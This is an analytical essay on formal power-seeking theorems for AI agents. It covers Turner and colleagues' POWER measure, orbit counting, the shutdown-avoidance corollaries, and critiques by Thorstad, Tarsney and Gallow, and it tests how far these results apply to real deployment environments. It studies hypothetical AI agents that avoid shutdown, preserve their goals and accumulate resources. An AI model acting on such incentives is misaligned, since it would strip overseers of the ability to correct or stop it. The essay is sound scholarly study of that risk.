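# How real deployment environments differ from the toy models behind power-seeking theorems

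## What do the power-seeking theorems say, and about what kind of environment?

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about idealised agents whose goals an observer does not know. For a modelled environment and a choice between two actions, they give conditions under which one action is better for most of the goals the agent might have. In the most closely studied environments, the better action tends to keep more options open to the agent, and the worse one often leads to shutdown. The best-known results come from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, a NeurIPS paper by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021). In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) treats these results as the leading formal argument for expecting dangerous behaviour from advanced AI, but disputes that they justify that expectation. The environments in the proofs are finite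 graphs, and the illustrations are very small graphs in which some moves cannot be undone. An AI agent that edits files on a server or books flights works in a different kind of environment, and how far the theorems apply to it depends on how closely that environment resembles the graphs.

The idea behind the theorems is older than the mathematics. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers took explicit steps to prevent it. In a 2008 conference talk (transcribed in Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*), he used his standard illustration, a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so shutdown is a very bad outcome under its goal, and a capable robot would act to prevent it even if nobody had made survival part of that goal.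 Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that certain means, including survival and resources, raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

Thorstad points out that this sentence joins the claim that something would help with many goals to the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Turner and colleagues connect the two claims by assuming that their agent perfectly maximises a single reward function, which contains everything that matters to it, including any moral objections. It remains to define "a wide range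 of goals" exactly and to find out which features of an environment make the convergence happen.

### A fork with four endings

The power-seeking theorems are about Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP models an environment as a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. It can be drawn as a state graph, with points for states and arrows for possible transitions.

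Here is a graph with six states. From the start state, the agent can go left to an ending, L, or right to a hub. From the hub, it can go to any of three more endings, A, B or C. No arrow leads backwards. Each ending is a terminal state, which the agent can never leave.

A reward function assigns a number to each state and represents the agent's goal. In the fork, the start and the hub give zero reward, and the four endings have independent random rewards, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent in an ending collects that ending's reward at every step. Later rewards are weighted by the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. An agent with γ near 0 considers little beyond its next move, and raising γ makes it more patient. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most discounted reward under the reward function.

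For the fork one can work out the optimal policy by hand. Write $r_L$ for the reward at L and $M$ for the largest of the three rewards on the right. Going left pays $r_L$ from the first step onwards, which sums to

$$\gamma r_L + \gamma^2 r_L + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, r_L .$$

Going right gives no reward at the hub and then $M$ at every step from the second onwards, for a discounted total of $\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma} M$. Right is therefore optimal exactly when $\gamma M \ge r_L$. For a very patient agent, γ is close to 1, so the agent goes right in nearly every case where the ending with the highest reward is on the right. Each of the four endings is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them are on the right, so the patient agent goes right for about three quarters of reward draws.

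That answer depends on the discount rate γ. Since $r_L$ is uniform, it falls below $\gamma M$ with probability $\gamma M$, which averages out to $3\gamma/4$. The right branch is therefore optimal for about 67 per cent of draws at γ = 0.9 and for exactly half at γ = 2/3. Below that, most draws favour the left, because L's reward starts one step earlier. This head start is an arbitrary feature of the example. Adding one empty corridor state between the start and L puts every ending two steps away, and right is then optimal for three quarters of draws at any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. One of the three main results applies only to the version with the corridor.

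### POWER

To prove anything about seeking power, Turner and colleagues needed a measure of it. They took up a view common among philosophers, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and turned it into an average. Let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the optimal value of state $s$ under reward function $R$, that is, the discounted reward an optimal agent collects from $s$ onwards. Averaging this over reward functions gives a first version of the measure. It has two defects. It credits the agent with the reward of the state it already occupies, over which it has no control, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The final definition corrects both:

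$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[\,V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\,\big].$$

The subtraction removes the present state's reward, and the factor in front rescales the rest to an average reward per step. (The capitals distinguish the defined quantity from the everyday word.)

The agent has no choices at the left ending, so its optimal value there is $r_L/(1-\gamma)$. Subtracting $r_L$ and rescaling gives $r_L$, which averages 1/2. At the hub, the same steps give $M$, the largest of three uniform draws, which averages 3/4. The largest of $n$ such draws averages $n/(n+1)$, so each additional ending raises POWER by less than the one before. The values 1/2 and 3/4 hold at every discount rate because the hub is one step from its endings. In larger graphs, POWER varies with $\gamma$, and near $\gamma = 1$ it depends mainly on where the agent can eventually settle and very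 little on the states it passes through.

At the start of the fork, a patient agent can still reach all four endings, so its POWER is 4/5. Going right reduces it to 3/4, and going left reduces it to 1/2. Turner and colleagues define power-seeking by comparing actions: one action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much. By that definition, an agent that goes right "seeks power" even though its options shrink, because they would shrink more if it went left. This is much weaker than the ordinary sense of the phrase, which suggests accumulating power or having power over somebody. Thorstad makes the related point that an agent that wants to save the whales also does well to put itself in a strong position to save them, so high POWER is as compatible with that goal as with any other.

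The theorems are not true by definition, even though POWER measures how well optimal agents can do. Turner and colleagues constructed a small environment in which, with uniform random rewards and γ at 1, one move leads to a state with POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with POWER of 2/3, yet the move to the lower-POWER state is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. Everything that an agent can settle into from the lower-POWER state is also available from the higher-POWER one, but for most reward functions going through the higher-POWER state is a detour. POWER is an average over reward functions, so it depends on how much an agent can gain under each one, while the chance that an action is optimal depends only on the share of reward functions that favor it. The link between the two depends on the structure of the graph, and the theorems are about which structures produce it.

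### What "most" counts

The figure of three quarters came from uniform, independent rewards, and a different belief about the agent's goal gives a different figure. For example, someone certain that all the reward is at L will be certain that the agent goes left. An earlier version of the theory assumed independent, identically distributed rewards. The published version removes that assumption by holding the environment fixed and shuffling the rewards.

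Suppose the endings carry 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 in some order. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four endings. In six of them 0.9 lands on L and a patient agent goes left; in the other eighteen it goes right. The numbers themselves are irrelevant so long as they differ. Turner and colleagues use the word orbit for the full collection of reshuffled versions of a reward function (in their definition the start and the hub join in the shuffling too, which leaves the proportion here at three quarters). They then compare two quantities, such as the POWER of two states or the chances that two actions are optimal, by a kind of vote within the orbit. For quantities $f_1$ and $f_2$ that depend on a distribution $D$ over reward functions, they write $f_1 \ge_{\text{most}} f_2$ when, for every $D$ of the relevant class,

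$$\#\{D' \in \text{orbit}(D) : f_1(D') > f_2(D')\} \;\ge\; \#\{D' \in \text{orbit}(D) : f_1(D') < f_2(D')\}.$$

The definition also covers a single known reward function, which counts as a distribution with all its weight on that function. The comparison ignores ties. If one counts them as agreement, the inequality $f_1 \ge f_2$ holds in at least half of every orbit, so "most reward functions" in this literature means at least half of the versions of any reward function that one gets by swapping which states receive which rewards.

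The proofs pair each reward assignment that favours left with one that favours right. If an assignment makes left optimal for the patient agent, swapping the rewards of L and A puts the highest reward at A, which makes right optimal. Different left-favouring assignments always produce different right-favouring ones, because undoing the swap recovers the original. So whatever the reward values are, at least as many ways of assigning them favour right as favour left.

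The fork has three such exchanges, L with A, with B and with C, and their results never coincide, so the vote is three to one. *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* (Turner, 2021) generalised this: if the smaller set of options fits into the larger one n times without overlap, then at least n/(n+1) of the versions of every reward function favour the larger set. Turner also suggested that in the real world, with trillions of things to do while alive and very few when dead, nearly all versions would make survival optimal. In May 2023 he added a note calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", arguing that reward functions are not goals and real policies are not optimal.

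The theorems count every reshuffling of a reward function across states equally, but the reshufflings are not equally likely to occur in practice. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Some reshufflings hardly count as goals at all. For example, a reward based on the number of unanswered emails gives the same value to every state with the same count. Shuffling the rewards across states destroys that pattern and leaves a function that nobody would know how to write down. Turner lists this among the things his results do not account for.

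Thorstad extends the objection with an example about himself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he was ever likely to become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he might do increases the number of permutations that favour crime, yet he remains about as likely to commit one as before. This objection seems right. Counting permutations shows that more of them favour the larger branch of the graph than the smaller one, but predicting what a particular system will do also requires a premise about how it got its goals. Turner and colleagues offer partial support for such a premise by suggesting that versions of a reward function that avoid bad power-seeking may be hard to specify, but they don't derive this.

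### The three main results

The theorems compare sets of options, and they need an exact notion of an option. Turner and colleagues use the visit distribution: for a policy π followed from state s, add up how often the agent is in each state, with later visits discounted,

$$f^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[e_{s_t}],$$

where $e_{s_t}$ is a vector with a 1 in the place of the state occupied at time t and 0 elsewhere. Multiply the visit distribution by the rewards and the result is the value of the policy. One set of visit distributions contains a copy of another if, by exchanging some pairs of states and leaving the rest alone, one can turn every member of the smaller set into a member of the larger.

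**Proposition 6.9: keeping options open tends to be optimal.** Let $F_a$ be the set of visit distributions available to an agent that takes action a at state s, and $F_{a'}$ the set for action a′. Suppose $F_a$ contains a copy of $F_{a'}$. Suppose also that, from s, the agent can reach the states that lie beyond a and a′ only by taking those actions (or equivalent ones). Then for every discount rate from 0 to 1,

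$$P(s,a,\gamma) \ge_{\text{most}} P(s,a',\gamma),$$

where P is the probability that the action is optimal. A companion statement for POWER needs a different side condition, that the agent cannot return to s after taking a′: on average, a then leads to states with at least as much POWER, again for most distributions over reward functions. If a also offers some worthwhile option beyond the copy, the reverse inequality fails, so the tilt is strict.

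The fork with the corridor meets all of these conditions. Swapping the corridor with the hub, and L with A, turns the only path on the left into one of the three paths on the right. The plain fork does not qualify, because its left path ends after one step and no swap of states can turn it into a path that ends after two. This fits the earlier calculation that, without the corridor, right was optimal for only $3\gamma/4$ of draws, which is less than half for an impatient agent. For a result to hold at every discount rate, the paths must match step by step, and Turner and colleagues themselves call such symmetries hard to satisfy.

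**Theorem 6.13: average-optimal policies tend towards larger sets of long-run states.** The demand for matching steps disappears if the agent is so patient that only its average reward per step counts. What matters then is how it divides its time in the long run. Turner and colleagues describe this by recurrent state distributions,

$$\text{RSD}(s) = \Big\{ \lim_{\gamma\to 1} (1-\gamma) f^{\pi,s}(\gamma) : \pi \text{ a policy} \Big\}.$$

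An agent that settles at A has a recurrent state distribution with all its weight on A. An agent that alternates for ever between two states has one with half on each. Now let D and D′ be two sets of these distributions, both available from s. If D contains a copy of D′, and if the distributions in D and D′ share no states with any other long-run option that could be strictly best for some reward function, then

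$$P(D,\text{average}) \ge_{\text{most}} P(D',\text{average}),$$

so that for most reward functions the agent is at least as likely to end up in D as in D′. The plain fork qualifies, with no corridor needed: D contains the three endings on the right, D′ contains L, and exchanging L with A supplies the copy. Since D also has B and C, which could each be best for some reward function, the tilt is strict.

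The theorem concerns where an agent ends up, not how it gets there. It supports a conclusion about which of two actions an agent will take only when those actions lead to separate sets of long-run states. Turner and colleagues write that such choices "seem reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions". If the agent could get back from one branch to the other, the two sets would merge and the theorem would no longer support a conclusion about the first action.

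**Corollary 6.14: average-optimal policies tend not to end in any single resting state.** Call a state a resting state if the agent can stay in it indefinitely (Turner and colleagues use the term 1-cycle). Let x be a resting state that the agent can reach from s, and suppose that it can also reach at least one other. Then

$$P(\text{RSD}(s)\setminus\{e_x\},\text{average}) \ge_{\text{most}} P(\{e_x\},\text{average}).$$

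If there is a third resting state, the reverse inequality fails. This result requires the least of the graph among the three. We don't need to check for symmetry, because any single resting state is a copy of any other and the rest outnumber it. In the fork, the corollary applies to A as well as L, so a patient agent tends not to end at A either. The agent does pass through the hub on the way to wherever it ends, which is consistent with the corollary.

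### From resting states to shutdown

A robot moving about a room can stand still in the centre, so the centre is a resting state. By Corollary 6.14, most reward functions make it average-optimal for the robot to end up doing something other than standing there, though it may still cross the centre any number of times. The corollary also applies to shutdown, but shutdown is a terminal state, which an agent cannot leave. To end up elsewhere, the agent must therefore never enter it.

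Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, keeping the game's movements but discarding its score. They consider a moment when the player would die by going left into a ghost. Death leads to a "game over" screen, a terminal state that shows the final configuration. The other directions lead to thousands of long-run possibilities, many of them resting states, and going left reaches none of these. By the corollary, most reward functions make it average-optimal to end somewhere other than that screen. Every other place to end lies in the other directions, so for most reward functions the average-optimal move is to avoid the ghost, even though most of those functions don't resemble points for eating dots.

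The argument is sound but narrower than it first appears. Each "game over" screen records its own final configuration, so many of the other possible end states are also deaths, only later ones. A reward function that favours one of these later deaths above everything else still counts as one that avoids this ghost now. The corollary shows only that one immediate terminal state is avoided in favour of a large set of alternatives, and the size of that set depends on how the modeller divides the world into states.

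The claim about shutdown also depends on the discount rate. Turner and colleagues base it on Corollary 6.14, which concerns average reward. Thorstad, simplifying, extends it to every discount rate, which is too broad. In the plain fork, with γ = 1/2 and L as the shutdown state, avoiding shutdown is optimal for only three eighths of draws. POWER varies continuously up to γ = 1, so a strict advantage in POWER there persists for discount rates close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues left for later work whether the same is true of optimal behaviour.

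"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" goes further in its discussion than in its theorems. It says that average-optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them where physically possible, and it conjectures that with γ near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents in the environment. The conjecture comes closest to Omohundro's original worry, but no theorem in the paper proves it. Thorstad fairly complains that the paper offers it without extended argument.

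### What the setting assumes

The three results hold wherever their conditions hold, and everything in them takes place inside a model with these features:

- There are finitely many states and finitely many actions.
- The agent observes the full state at every step. Nothing relevant is hidden from it, and it has no need to remember anything.
- The transition probabilities are fixed, and an optimal agent acts as if it knew them. Transitions may be random, though irregular randomness makes the exact copies in Theorem 6.13 harder to find.
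- There is one agent. An opponent, a customer or an operator with an off switch can appear only as part of the transition probabilities. Turner and colleagues say plainly that they have no formal account of when POWER-seeking disempowers anybody else.
- Reward attaches to states and adds up over time with discounting. The philosopher Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, counts this as a fairly specific assumption about goals, and works instead with finite decision trees and an arbitrary utility function over final outcomes.
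- The agent plays optimally for its reward function. (Turner and others later obtained related results for agents that do not.)
- Shutdown is a terminal state: one point in the graph, with no arrow out.

Tarsney concludes that a thesis about a wide range of goals and environments can get only limited support from results that depend on substantial assumptions about them, though he thinks the thesis contains an important element of truth. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to generalise beyond finite MDPs, and thought more complex environments would probably produce stronger incentives to seek power. They also cautioned that many real tasks are only partially observable, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that their results "do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power".

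## How often do real choices have the structure the proofs need?

The theorems apply to a real choice only if one branch contains a relabelled copy of what the other offers and the two branches lead to separate regions of the state graph. If either condition is missing, the proof fails and its conclusion can be false.

### Copies and separate regions

Relabelling changes the names of states but not the probabilities. If going left leads to one ending with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the right branch must offer a split of exactly 0.9 and 0.1 somewhere, and 0.89 and 0.11 would not count. Turner and colleagues therefore concede that irregular randomness can make Theorem 6.13 hard to apply, and they hope later work will address "almost similar" sets of long-run outcomes. Randomness can also undermine their Pac-Man argument, because Corollary 6.14 requires at least two resting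 states that the agent can be certain of reaching. If one ghost moves at random and the final screen records its position, no policy makes any particular later screen certain, and the corollary no longer applies.

Small mismatches probably do little harm. Tarsney observes that the chance of a random agent choosing one option over another varies continuously with the probabilities each option offers, so for a given distribution of goals, a slightly imperfect copy changes that chance only slightly. Large mismatches can matter more. Suppose that going left always leads to L, and going right leads to A or B with equal probability. If one ending is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0, right is better in two of the three possible arrangements. If two endings are worth 1 and one is worth 0, left is better in two of the three. Which move is better in most arrangements therefore depends on the set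 of rewards.

Separation matters because the proofs work by swapping rewards, and a swap can change the value of options outside the comparison. Suppose a start state offers three moves. One leads to L, one leads to A, and the third is a gamble that ends at A or at another ending, X, with equal probability. L and A are copies of each other, so without the gamble each would be best equally often. Now distribute rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 among L, A and X. Of the six arrangements, L is best in three, A in two and the gamble in one. The counts for L and A differ because swapping their rewards doesn't always turn a case where L is best into one where A is best. With 0.9 at L, 0 at A and 1 at X, L is best, but after the swap the gamble is worth 0.95 and A only 0.9.

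Turner and colleagues expect such forks where actions are irreversible, but irreversibility helps only with the separation, and the copies have to come from regularity in the environment. For example, if a robot can move among three similar rooms, its state consists of a room number and a position in the room, and changing the number turns anything it could do in one room into something it could do in another. Many training environments are regular in this way, but ordinary irreversible choices need not be. A firm that sells its only warehouse may be unable to undo the sale, but its prospects without the warehouse need not have the same probabilities as any part of its prospects with it.

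A robot crossing a room with a vase in it comes closer to the structure the proofs need. Turner and colleagues suggest that by Proposition 6.9 optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately. The relabelling swaps each state in which the vase is intact with the otherwise identical state in which it is broken. Every course of action available after breaking the vase then has a counterpart in which the vase stays intact, and a robot that spares the vase can still break it later. But the swap doesn't change a goal that ignores the vase, such as clean floors, and under such a goal the two actions are equally good. The tendency to spare the vase therefore comes entirely from goals that depend on its condition. If breaking the vase also saves a step, the two branches no longer match step by step, and a robot rewarded for clean floors has a reason to break it.

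### When keeping options open is a detour

The regions overlap in the environment that Turner and colleagues use to separate POWER from optimality. The following small graph reproduces their figures. From the start, the agent can go north to a state N or north-east to a junction, J. At N, it can stay forever or move on to J. The junction leads to two endings, A and B, and no arrow leads back. Each state has an independent reward, uniform between 0 and 1.

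A very patient agent at N can settle at N, A or B, which gives N a POWER of 3/4. At J it can settle only at A or B, which gives J a POWER of 2/3, so going north seeks more POWER.

It is optimal, however, only when N itself has the highest reward of the three, which happens with probability 1/3. Suppose that A has the highest instead. Both routes lead there, but the northern one takes longer:

$$\text{north: } N, J, A, A, \dots \qquad\qquad \text{north-east: } J, A, A, A, \dots$$

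As γ approaches 1, the difference in total reward between the two routes approaches $r_N - r_A$, which is negative because A has the higher reward. The same holds for B, so north-east is optimal with probability 2/3. An agent that already knows its goal doesn't choose a route just because it leads to more options.

Theorem 6.13 doesn't settle the first move here, because A and B can be reached after either move. The example also counts against a popular summary of the theorems, that most goals favour keeping options open. Most goals favour going north-east even though it permanently closes off N, because most of the places worth reaching lie beyond that move. An irreversible step is bad for most goals when it leaves little to reach, as death and shutdown do in these models.

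The result depends on the single step an agent loses by going north first. That step would not matter to an agent that cared only about its average reward over an infinite future. But the figures of 1/3 and 2/3 come from policies that are optimal as γ approaches 1, and a lost step still affects their discounted return.

### Tarsney's decision trees

Tarsney removes time steps. His agent moves through a finite decision tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome, and it maximises the expected utility of that outcome. Delay affects utility only if it is part of the outcome. If the three outcomes are just N, A and B, an agent that likes A or B best is indifferent between the two routes, and Tarsney has indifferent agents choose at random. The agent goes north in the third of cases where N is best and in half of the rest, which gives a probability of 2/3. These odds are the reverse of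 those in the detour graph, although the agent can settle in the same places.

Each strategy in a decision tree produces a lottery, meaning a probability for each final outcome. Tarsney equates an agent's power with the set of lotteries it can choose from. His "random agent" has a utility function drawn from an unknown distribution that meets three conditions: swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change the probabilities, no region of possible utility functions has probability zero, and the agent almost certainly doesn't value all outcomes equally. He then compares options by the sets of lotteries they offer.

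| Relation | Option 1 gives more power than option 2 when | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | option 1 offers every lottery that option 2 offers, and others besides | is more likely to choose option 1 |
| Interiority | all of option 2's lotteries lie strictly inside option 1's set, not on its edge | chooses option 1 with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | option 1's set includes option 2's set after some relabelling of outcomes, and other lotteries besides | is at least as likely to choose option 1 |

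Under inclusion, the agent does at least as well with the larger set, because that set contains its favorite lottery from the smaller one. Some utility functions strictly prefer one of the extra lotteries. Under interiority, the agent can always do better with the larger set. It can take the best lottery in the smaller set and move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, and the result still lies in the larger set. Such an agent would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get the more powerful position.

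Permuted inclusion is the closest of the three to the copies in the theorems, and it gives the weakest result. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up gives three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, with probabilities 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 and 1/6, 2/3, 1/6. Swapping the labels of the first two outcomes turns the upward lottery into one of the downward ones, so going down gives more power. Yet the agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second and down if it prefers the second, and these preferences are equally likely. The extra lottery appeals only to agents that would have gone down without it. A fourth relation, which requires the relabelled set to lie in the interior, makes the more powerful option strictly more likely again.

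The choice between survival and destruction fits the inclusion relation well, given a little idealisation. A destroyed agent has only one lottery available, and a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing. Most other choices don't fit. Tarsney grants that most if not all choices involve trade-offs, with each action closing off something that another leaves open, and that inclusion and interiority will therefore rarely, if ever, rank a real agent's options.

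He also proves that no cleverer measure can fill the gap. No ranking of all possible decision trees has the property that a random agent is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked of two trees, and equally likely to choose either when they rank equal. With three outcomes, the proof compares these options:

- The agent can rule out one outcome and get each of the other two with probability 1/2.
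- The agent can raise one outcome to probability 3/5 and leave the others at 1/5 each.

An agent that is easy to please, with one outcome worth 0 and two worth 1, gets 1 on average from ruling out the bad outcome and 4/5 from making one of the good ones more likely. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and two worth 0, gets 1/2 from ruling out a bad outcome and 3/5 from making the good one more likely. Which option a random agent probably takes depends on which kind of agent is more common, and we can't tell that if we know nothing about their goals. The coin toss in the earlier example divided goals in the same way.

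Absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, involves no trade-offs because it rules out no outcome. No other position is therefore better under any utility function, and by continuity nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. He concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of reaching such a position, unless their prospects are already very good without it or the downsides of trying are very large. It may predict little in a world of many strong actors, where nobody comes close to absolute power and seeking it rules out things like a quiet private life. This seems right, and it limits how far the argument applies to ordinary deployments. For example, an agent that can issue refunds up to a fixed amount has no option that resembles absolute power.

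### What random desires favour

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* tests the thesis on an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are sampled randomly from all possible desires. Each way the world might turn out is assigned a number for how well it satisfies her. These numbers are independent and have the same expected value, and each is distributed symmetrically around that value. Gallow proves that in a one-off decision between any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, however different their consequences.

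That looks like a contradiction of Turner and colleagues, but it isn't one. A single act in Gallow's proof corresponds to a complete plan, such as "go right, then go to A". Any two plans in the four-ending fork are evenly matched. Three of the four plans, however, begin by going right. Once Gallow turns to decisions with several stages, and to menus of more than two acts, he finds three biases:

- **Sia is biased towards choices that leave less up to chance.** This result assumes normally distributed desires. An act that spreads its probability over many possible worlds averages good and bad together, so its expected utility tends to be middling, and a middling act is seldom the best of three or more.
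- **Sia is biased towards preserving her desires.** In Gallow's example she can choose between *a* and *b* with her present desires, or change her desires and then certainly choose *a*. Keeping them gives her the better of two worlds and changing them gives her one. If the desires for all three worlds have the same distribution, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3.
- **Sia is biased towards choices that allow more choices later.** In the fork with four endings, this is the familiar three quarters for a patient agent.

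Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement. An option that leads to more choices can even be less safe. Suppose that Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Playing opens up many more plans, so if Sia commits to one complete plan at the outset, she will probably play, other things being equal. Gallow also stresses that a bias towards an act makes it more likely than its rivals, but not necessarily likely. Even the case for desire preservation is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

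Gallow and Tarsney differ partly because they count different things as outcomes. Gallow argues that for real decisions, the description of a world should include which act the agent chose, because the agent may care about that. Two different acts then can't lead to the same world, so they have no available lotteries in common. Under this description, the lotteries available after one act never include those available after a rival act, and the acts can be compared only by relabelling outcomes.

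### A budget for computing or for data

Suppose an AI agent runs a small research programme whose budget covers either a year of computing time or a licence to a medical dataset. With the computing time it can attempt any one of three projects on data it already has, each with a 60 per cent chance of success. With the dataset it can attempt one medical project, with a 90 per cent chance. It may also leave its purchase unused, and a failed project produces nothing.

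The two regions are separate if neither purchase is refundable and no more money is coming. If a second budget arrives next year, the agent can buy the other item then, so the regions merge. In that case, the better first purchase is the one that gets the agent what it wants sooner, as in the detour graph.

Neither purchase's options contain a copy of the other's, because relabelling cannot turn a 90 per cent chance into a 60 per cent one, and the dataset offers one project while the computing time offers three. Inclusion also fails, because the medical project requires the dataset and the others require the computing time. Permuted inclusion is less strict than an exact copy, since the agent can lower a chance of success by sometimes not using its purchase. But the agent cannot raise a 60 per cent chance to 90, so permuted inclusion doesn't rank the purchases either.

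One can still ask what most goals would favour, at the price of an assumption about goals. Let producing nothing be worth 0, and let the four successful projects have independent values, uniform between 0 and 1. Write $M$ for the largest of the three values on the computing side and $r$ for the value of the medical project. Computing is better when $0.6M > 0.9r$, or $\tfrac{2}{3}M > r$. This is the inequality of the plain fork with 2/3 in the place of γ, so computing is better with probability

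$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Computing leads to three possible projects and the dataset to only one, yet the goals split evenly between them. Gallow's biases don't break the tie, because one favours computing, which allows more choices later, and the other favours the dataset, which leaves less to chance. He measures how little is left to chance by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 1 when the outcome is certain. The medical project scores 0.91 and each computing project 0.72. If the medical project's chance of success rises to 95 per cent, most goals favour the dataset.

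If an agent can get a budget large enough for both purchases without giving anything up, that budget allows everything that either purchase allows, and inclusion ranks it above the smaller one. These relations can therefore rank having more money above having less even where they cannot rank two ways of spending it. But real budgets seldom grow without the agent giving something up. Gallow remarks that he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. An agent that must spend a month arguing for the larger budget, and may be refused, also faces a trade-off.

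## What happens to the result when actions can be undone?

An action is reversible if the agent can later return to the state it left. Reversible actions merge regions, just as a second budget merges the two regions in the research programme by letting the agent buy whatever it passed over the first time. Adding ways back can change a state's POWER a great deal without changing the optimal first move.

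### A limit on differences in POWER

Turner and colleagues prove one result about reversible moves, Proposition 5.5. Suppose that all rewards lie between b and c, and that the agent can get from s to s′ in one step, and back in one step, with certainty. Then

$$\big|\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) - \text{POWER}(s',\gamma)\big| \le (c-b)(1-\gamma).$$

With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, the normalised values of the two states can differ by at most 0.01. An agent in the worse state can move to the better one in one step and then act as it would have if it had started there. It loses at most one step's worth of reward, which has a weight of 1 − γ in the normalised average.

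The argument extends to longer trips. The proof uses the fact that if the agent can certainly move from s to s′ in one step, then

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) \ge (1-\gamma)\,b + \gamma\,\text{POWER}(s',\gamma).$$

For a trip of k steps from $s_0$ to $s_k$, apply this once per step:

$$\text{POWER}(s_0,\gamma) \ge (1-\gamma^k)\,b + \gamma^k\,\text{POWER}(s_k,\gamma).$$

POWER never exceeds c, so rearranging gives

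$$\text{POWER}(s_k,\gamma) - \text{POWER}(s_0,\gamma) \le (c-b)(1-\gamma^k).$$

Here k is the length of the trip from the worse state to the better one. A quick trip in the other direction doesn't help. For rewards from 0 to 1, the largest possible gaps are:

| Length of the trip | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 10 steps | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
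| 100 steps | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 steps | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

Two states can never differ by more than 1, so an entry of 1.00 means that being able to return guarantees practically nothing. The result depends on how the length of the return trip compares with 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. At γ = 0.99 that number is 100, and a return trip of 100 steps already allows a large gap between the two states.

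### One way back

In the fork with four endings, add a single arrow from L back to the start and leave A, B and C permanent. An agent at L can now stay there, or it can go back to the start, on to the hub and into the best of the other three endings, where it arrives on the third step. As before, $r_L$ is the reward at L and M is the largest reward on the right. The POWER of L becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(r_L,\ \gamma^2 M)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{3}{10}\gamma^4 .$$

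(For a fixed number x between 0 and 1, the larger of $r_L$ and x averages (1 + x²)/2, and M² averages 3/5.) Near γ = 1, L's POWER is about 4/5, up from 1/2 when L was permanent. The hub's POWER stays at 3/4 because the hub still leads only to A, B and C. Once γ exceeds about 0.956, L has more POWER than the hub, so by the definition in the theorems, the agent seeks more POWER by going left.

Yet the optimal first move is the same as before for every reward draw. If the best ending is A, an agent that goes left first collects $r_L$ once and then reaches A two steps later than it would have by going right. As γ approaches 1, this detour reduces its total reward by $2M - r_L$, which is positive because M is larger than $r_L$. If the best ending is L, the agent goes to L, stays there and never uses the arrow. The first move is also unchanged at any other discount rate, because right is still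 optimal exactly when $\gamma M \ge r_L$, which holds for $3\gamma/4$ of draws. At γ = 0.99, going right is optimal for about 74 per cent of draws, even though it leads to less POWER.

The same reasoning holds in any graph without chance events. An optimal policy assigns an action to each state, so if going left is optimal at the start, it is still optimal when the agent comes back. An optimal agent therefore has no reason to go left, return and then go right. The way out of L is useful to an agent that went there by mistake, was put there, or has changed goals since. It raises POWER at L because POWER averages over all the reward functions an agent there might have, including the many under which L is a bad place.

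The arrow from L also breaks a condition of Proposition 6.9. The proposition's result about POWER applies only if the agent cannot return to the start after going left.

### Ofer's objection

In a LessWrong discussion of an earlier version of the paper, a commenter named Ofer argued to Turner that reversible actions are a problem for POWER when rewards are independent and identically distributed. For a very patient agent, seeking POWER always means preferring a reversible action to an irreversible one. If the only reversible action is to stay put, seeking POWER means staying put forever. But if an irreversible action is the only way to reach many endings, that action is optimal for most goals.

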